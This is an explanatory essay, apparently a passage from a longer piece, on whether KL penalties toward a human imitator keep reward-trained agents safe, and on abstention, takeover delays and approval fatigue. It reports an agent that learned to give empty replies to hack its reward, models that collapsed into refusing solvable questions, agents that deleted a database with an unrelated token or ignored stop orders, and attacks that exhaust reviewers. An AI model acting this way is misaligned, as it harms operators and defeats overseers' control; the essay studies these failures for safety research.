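Abstention is a partial answer to Barnett. If no human has ever been in a certain situation, the recordings contain little evidence of what one would do, so a careful imitator's models should make different predictions, and it should ask a person what to do. But that person would have no precedent for the decision either.

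Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want human extinction or mass death, and that an AI system could imitate them. Grilo answered that such people are unlikely to have the resources to train the most powerful models.

### Imitating the result of earlier imitation

Imitation might also be a repeated step in building AI systems smarter than people. A person works with an AI adviser slightly smarter than they are, following rules meant to ensure that bad advice doesn't leave them worse off on average. Developers record what the two do together and train an imitator to reproduce it. The imitator then takes the person's place with a smarter adviser, and the process repeats.

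This is much harder for an imitator than copying an administrator's commands. The imitator has to reproduce the person's judgement about which advice to reject, in situations that become less like the original recordings with every round. The next imitator also learns any error that survives a round. Adam Shimi raised this concern about a similar scheme in the 2021 discussion, and Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds could be combined but would grow.

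The imitator would also have to keep learning as a person does. An administrator who spends six months on an unfamiliar system ends up understanding it, and an imitator trained on recordings made before then may not. Its developers could record how people learn over months and train it to imitate that too, but nobody has shown that this works well enough. If they instead add a different method of learning, such as training for reward, the agent is no longer purely an imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it.

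## Does the safeguard survive training for reward?

When developers train an imitator of human text for reward, they often add a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the agent close to that imitator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, in which training searches for the policy π that maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(π || imitator).

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of doing what it did and the imitator's, averaged over the agent's behaviour. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do once in 1,000 runs, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). If the imitator would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules it out.

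Other measures of distance lack this property. An agent limited to a total variation distance of 0.01 from the imitator could wipe the company's archive 1% of the time, even if the imitator never would. Cohen and colleagues proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely.

A KL penalty compares the agent with a model of the administrator. It would be good protection if it compared the agent with the actual administrator.

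### Honest uncertainty leaves room for an optimiser

On an unfamiliar storage system, even a well-calibrated imitator can't rule out every command the administrator would never type. It might give a probability of one in 1,000 to wiping a volume that the administrator would certainly keep, and acting alone it would wipe such a volume that often. But if the reward happens to favour free disk space, an agent trained for reward can wipe the volume every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of just 6.9 nats.

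An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the human. Suppose the administrator never deletes a certain volume, while the imitator and the agent each delete it with probability 1%. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, and the divergence from the administrator to the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. But the divergence from the agent to the administrator is infinite, and it stays infinite for any smaller positive probability.

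Training on recordings reduces only the divergence from the administrator to the imitator. This divergence is large if the imitator leaves out something the administrator does, but it barely increases if the imitator adds a small chance of doing something the administrator never does.

### One new event is enough

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a model of the human and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They assume near-maximal reward is a bad sign, because the surest way to get it may be to take control of the reward signal.

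Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first login to a new host. Once E happens, there is a policy with near-maximal expected reward whose divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the reward function, and d is a small constant. The remaining term is the length needed to specify the product of the target reward v and the probability ξ that the imitator assigned to the history so far. Lowering the target slightly may make this product simpler to specify.

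The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the administrator, and write a second one that behaves identically until E happens and pursues reward afterwards. This needs at most Δ extra bits, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no recording can change the ratio of their weights.
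3. This is true of every program on the list. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking.
4. The imitator then gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeker gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

The second programs resemble the treacherous models that Christiano and Cohen argued about. The danger in that argument was that such models might have enough weight to mislead the imitator by themselves, but here a tiny weight is enough because the optimiser searches for whatever probability they contribute.

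Δ also covers all the steps in the rest of the agent's life together. If Δ is 100 bits and the agent types a million commands after E, the average is 0.0001 bits per command. Before E, the agent can imitate, which uses none of its budget. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the administrator was. A total budget below Δ might still rule this policy out, but nobody can calculate Δ for a real model.

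### Why more recordings hardly help

The number of recordings does not appear in the bound. More recordings help only by including more simple events, such as a move to a new host, which are then no longer unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses only the passing of time, because reaching step T for the first time is itself an event. Some of the steps it relies on are too far in the future to matter to a real agent, but there are also nearby steps with short descriptions. There is a power of two between any step t and step 2t, and describing it takes little more than describing its exponent. Squaring the number of steps doubles the exponent, which adds about one bit to the description. For events of this kind, going from a million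 recorded commands to a trillion would raise the safe budget by only about 0.7 nats.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator in the KL constraint. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

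An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty did not restrain the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all. The team therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing, and the teacher gave empty replies less reliably. In both cases it used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which Mixtral itself gave further empty replies a high probability. When the team doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget,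 the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against 10 nats | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against 20 nats | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

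An agent limited to 10 nats of divergence from the imitator can do every time what the imitator would do in about one conversation out of 22,026 (e^10). With 20 nats, the figure is one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who repeatedly responded to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, their agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model imitated.

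They did not check the data, though, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple to describe because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern for a small one-off penalty.

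### Staying close to a pessimistic imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the pessimistic imitator. The probability it assigns to an action is never higher than the human's probability of taking that action, as long as the true model is among those it keeps.

The guarantee follows almost immediately. Let μ(a) be the human's probability of a sequence of actions a, and ν(a) the pessimistic imitator's. Since ν(a) ≤ μ(a),

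log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ log(π(a)/μ(a))

for every a, and averaging over the agent's behaviour gives KL(π || ν) ≥ KL(π || μ). Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the human. If the human would never wipe the archive, neither will the agent, however much reward it would get.

The pessimistic imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1, in which case there may be no ordinary policy that fits the budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent refuse to choose an action and, ideally, ask a human instead. They suggest giving a reward of zero to a run interrupted this way, so that the agent acts whenever the budget allows.

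The guarantee is much weaker for things the human does very rarely. With a budget of 10 nats, an event that has a one in a billion chance under the human can have a chance of about 52% under the agent. This limit comes from the KL divergence itself, so it would apply even with a perfect model of the human. To be safe, either the budget has to be small or the human's probability has to be exactly zero.

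In 2024 there was also no practical way to build the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues thought an ensemble might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe was possible, they were reluctant to rely on it without a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities. The agent would also still need human help. The theorem that requests for help become rare applies to an imitator that asks with all its leftover probability, but an agent seeking reward might ask less and so learn more slowly.

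The method also limits what the agent can achieve. A budget of 10 nats allows roughly what someone could get by choosing the best of 22,000 human attempts, which is a lot for a short task but very little for a lifetime of work. In an online discussion of the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Someone replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The response was that rewards extend further than behaviour, since people can reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

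### What developers do with the penalty now

Since 2024, many developers have weakened or dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, omits it because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the open models that dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report shows the divergence growing steadily during training. Without the penalty, no term in the objective keeps the agent's behavior close to that of the people it first imitated.

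Fixed rules are harder to exploit than learned rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites evidence that models exploit them too when the penalty for diverging from the starting model is weak. Even a strong penalty can fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that an agent can earn unlimited reward in this case while being no more useful than the starting model. The agent only has to produce the outputs with the largest reward errors a small fraction of the time, which barely changes its divergence. The reward models they tested did not seem to have errors of this kind.

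Some current methods use a KL term that has little to do with imitating people. DeepSeek built its V4 models by training specialists for reward and then merging them into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the merging step uses a KL divergence from the specialists, which pulls the final model towards systems already trained for reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the KL penalty compares the agent with a recent copy of itself to keep training stable.

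Other researchers build caution into the training method or the reward. Ackermann and colleagues steer training away from solutions where a small change in the model would greatly change its reward, and found that this worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. They don't show that the method avoids solutions in a wide region where the reward is wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward pessimistic, and its agents did better without a KL penalty than with one.

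Nobody appears to have published a test of reward training that starts from an abstaining imitator. The closest method is Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, which combines several models without further training. In its strictest version, an output's probability is at most R times the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, where R is the number of attempts. If one of the models matched the human exactly, the proof above would still work with ln R nats added to the budget for each output. With three attempts, that adds about 1.1 nats per output, but about 1,100 nats over 1,000 commands.

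### Teaching abstention through the reward

Researchers have used the reward itself to teach models to abstain. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one and gets zero for abstaining, which is the scoring *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends for benchmarks. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained on logic puzzles with higher penalties for wrong answers made fewer errors when they answered. They also declined some problems that models trained with lower penalties attempted.

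Training for reward can leave a model refusing almost every question, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). If p is the probability that the model answers, the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty are both proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no pull back towards its starting point. Refusing everything is also not far from the starting point in KL divergence. For a model that used to answer 88% of questions, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats per question.

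The collapse happens only when answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share part of the model's confidence signal, so that what the model learns from hard questions spreads to easy ones. It is easy to miss because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took at most ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Cohen and colleagues' proposal should avoid this particular problem because refusing scores zero and no outcome scores lower.

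GRPO, a popular training method, can also remove the effect of a large penalty for errors. It generates a group of responses to the same question and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If only one response gives an answer and the rest abstain, the size of the penalty cancels out. A penalty of a million then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. For an administrator's agent, that would defeat the purpose of setting a high penalty for a wrong deletion.

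Che and colleagues' fix is to make the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, with a score that rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers. A threshold decides when the model abstains, but only once it is in use. In their experiments, the model acted more often, and its accuracy and calibration also improved. An agent trained this way would have to attempt every command during training, including the ruinous ones, so it would need a copy of the company's servers to practise on. The method would also improve only the agent's confidence signal, and wouldn't limit what reward training had taught it to do when it was confident.

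## Is it safe to stop, and does the help arrive?

However an agent measures its doubt, the safeguard ends with the agent stopping or asking someone. Nearly all the guarantees assume that this does no harm and that a competent person answers at once. Vanessa Kosoy stated the first assumption in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, writing that a safe behaviour stays safe if the agent queries the user instead of making a prediction. Kosoy added that this assumption "can and should be questioned".

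How safe it is to abstain depends largely on when the agent does it. It can refuse a task before starting, stop partway through, or pause and wait for an answer. Refusing at the start is usually the least harmful because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. But if log files are filling a disk and the agent declines to clear them, the servers that use the disk may fail by morning.

### Half a migration

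Suppose the administrator's agent has to move a million customers' records from an old server to a new one. It works in batches, and customers start using the new server as soon as their batch is finished. The nightly backup covers only the old server until the agent adds the new one in the last step of the job.

At 2 a.m., after moving 500,000 customers, the agent sees an unfamiliar error and stops to ask. The administrator reads the question at 8 a.m. For six hours, half the customers have been placing orders on a server with no backup, and every transaction between customers on different servers has failed. Neither problem would have occurred if the agent had never started or had finished the job.

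The right decision can therefore change during a task, even if the agent's doubt stays the same. Suppose carrying on alone has a 2% chance of a mistake that would lose 1,000, so the expected loss is 20. Asking before the job starts delays it by a night and loses 1, so the agent should ask. Once the job is half done, each hour of waiting loses 10, so a six-hour wait would lose 60 and the agent should carry on. If the mistake would lose 1,000,000 instead, the expected loss from carrying on would be 20,000, and the agent should wait. Chow's penalty for refusing depends here on how far the job has got and how soon someone will answer, and the agent has to estimate both.

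Moving the customers back might be better than waiting, but that would be another migration with its own risks.

Stopping also takes an imitator off the demonstrator's path. If the careful administrator never left a migration half finished overnight, the recordings don't show how to resume one in the morning. Theorems on imitators that ask for help, such as Goel and colleagues' bound on regret after a handover, avoid this problem only by assuming the demonstrator takes over immediately.

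### How long a person takes to take over

The best measurements of handovers come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. Takeover time is measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions also have a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning timed for the average driver will be too short for many people.

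After turning the wheel, a driver still needs time to recover safely. Liang and colleagues looked at studies that recommended a time budget, which is how long before reaching its limit a car warns the driver. On average, the recommended budget left 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the takeover time. Researchers often test a budget of 7 seconds, but one study found that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

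Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, but a very early request can also be dangerous because a driver may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Some cars give drivers almost no warning that they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles that sometimes drifted out of their lanes. The vehicles alerted the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane, so a driver with the average reaction time would have responded more than two seconds too late.

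People also differ in how well they take over. *Highly automated driving*, a study of collisions during takeover, found that working memory was the most important factor in success. Drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, had a higher risk of collision, so choosing people for their self-control might not help.

These times don't apply directly to a server room. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds, but an agent at a command line can often wait an hour without harm, provided it has stopped at a safe point. However, the administrator may have more to catch up on than a driver does, because judging command 801 of a migration requires knowing what the first 800 did.

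### Approving without reading

People can also answer in time and still give the wrong answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study compared three ways of giving permission:

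| Way of giving permission | Overreaching actions that went through |
|---|---|
| The person approves or refuses every action | about 40% |
| A model reviews each action | about 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance | about 60% |

Participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. When asked, participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

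Fatigue is a common explanation for careless approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that sends a person five actions to approve and one that sends hundreds. By the 300th harmless request, the person is approving out of habit, so the guard that sends more can be less safe. If the first guard's five requests include 60% of the dangerous commands and an alert reviewer catches 95% of those, it stops 57% of all dangerous commands. The second guard sends every dangerous command for review, but if its tired reviewer catches only 30% of them, it stops fewer than the first.

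Yan's results do not fit this explanation neatly. The group with rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, yet approved more of the overreaching actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. But 18 prompts are too few to show how people would respond to 300, and the participants faced no real consequences.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

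An imitator also learns from careless approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. But Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator would treat each approval as evidence of what the administrator would do. If the administrator approves a deletion without reading the request, and the true model assigned that deletion zero probability, the imitator permanently discards the true model and loses its guarantees.

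Asking "What would you do here?" instead of "May I do this?" would give the imitator better evidence but would take more of the administrator's time.

### A thousand questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when many agents need help at the same time. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

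According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation. On the day of the outage it describes, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. The company has an interest in that explanation, and it gives no figures for the number of requests or the waiting times.

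The power outage that caused the questions may also have made them harder to answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

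Even a team with plenty of spare capacity can be overwhelmed in this way. Suppose 1,000 agents look after servers for different companies and share ten administrators. Normally each agent asks one question every ten hours, and each answer takes an administrator one minute. The administrators receive 100 questions an hour and could answer 600, so agents hardly ever wait.

Then a network fault fills every agent's screen with unfamiliar errors, and each working agent asks two questions an hour. Waiting agents ask nothing new, so the queue grows until the remaining agents ask a total of 600 questions an hour. At that point, 300 agents are working and 700 are waiting. The average wait is 700/600 of an hour, or 70 minutes. Half of this backlog builds up in the first 21 minutes.

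If such a fault lasts four hours and happens once a year, it adds only about 0.3% to the year's questions, so the annual average would not reveal the problem. The theoretical limits on queries don't rule it out, because they limit the total number and not how many arrive together.

The team would need at least 34 administrators to keep up during the fault. Answering faster would cost less than adding staff. If each answer took 30 seconds instead of a minute, the average wait would fall from 70 minutes to 20, which gives the administrators a strong reason to approve requests without reading them.

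When many questions have the same cause, one answer might settle them all. Waymo is giving its whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". But a wrong answer would also reach every agent.

In the discussion with Kosoy, Paul Christiano asked whether all aligned AI systems might block at the same time. If an event stopped every cautious system, the ones still running would be the least cautious.

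### Forced stops and looser thresholds

If an agent stops to ask for help whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar, an opponent could stop it and cause a surge of questions by making them look unfamiliar on purpose. In the example above, 500 needless questions an hour would use up all the administrators' spare capacity. PQ learning does not protect against this, because it allows the agent to abstain every time if an opponent chooses the new cases.

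The opponent might want to interrupt the service or tire the reviewers before sending a harmful request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that induce approval fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. These are predictions, not reports of actual attacks. A company could limit how many questions any one outside source can trigger, but the agent would still have to do something once it reached the limit.

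Companies also have commercial reasons to make their agents ask less often, since the public sees stalled taxis but not the accidents that stopping prevented. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale.

That may well be the right decision, since the cars crossed 7,000 dark signals successfully. But even if all the crossings were independent and free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about one in 2,300 at 95% confidence. Some of the crossings may also have gone well because a person confirmed the car's choice.

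The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more, so fewer manual approvals don't always mean less supervision. Watching for trouble may work when mistakes unfold slowly, but it would not have helped much at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

### Somewhere safe to stop

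The most direct remedy is to design a safe state that the agent can reach without help. As the San Francisco power cut continued, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. A car can wait for instructions much more safely when parked than in the middle of a junction. The fallback can therefore work in practice, but this was not a controlled test, and Waymo gave the order only after its cars had begun to block traffic.

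The database migration can have a safe state too. The agent could copy all the records while customers kept using the old server, check the copy and set up its backup, then switch everyone over in one short step. It would delete the old records only after the administrator had approved the result. If it stopped before the switch, the company would still have a working database and an incomplete spare copy. This requires paying for two servers and keeping the copy up to date as new orders arrive. Someone also has to work out in advance which states are safe, which may not be clear from the recordings.

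If the agent can't reach a safe state, an earlier warning gives people more time. Researchers have tested many fixed warning times for drivers, and longer ones improve takeovers up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each takeover will need and adding a buffer, but they say the approach needs further study. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, found that prediction methods still don't fully account for differences between drivers.

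An agent at a command line could instead work through its plan before starting and ask all its questions then, when refusing does the least harm. It could still meet surprises midway. For these, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that tool makers add prompts showing whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. The study did not test this suggestion.

Developers can also train agents to fail a task instead of improvising. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that would require Microsoft's own models to fail a task if completing it meant breaking the code's rules. A model would also have to stay within the permissions provided for the task and "never resist human interruption, override, correction, or shutdown". Any AI system it delegated work to would have the same restrictions. Under these rules,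 the PocketOS agent would have had to give up when its credentials didn't work, instead of using an unrelated access token.

Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Nobody knows yet how reliably its models will follow the code, and agents have ignored simpler instructions. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent then carried on using another approach.

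Limits outside the model, such as access tokens that don't permit deletion, work even if the agent ignores its instructions. But they can stop an agent at a bad moment. If the agent in the original migration had obeyed a rule to fail, or had lost its permissions halfway through, half the customers would still have been on a server with no backup.
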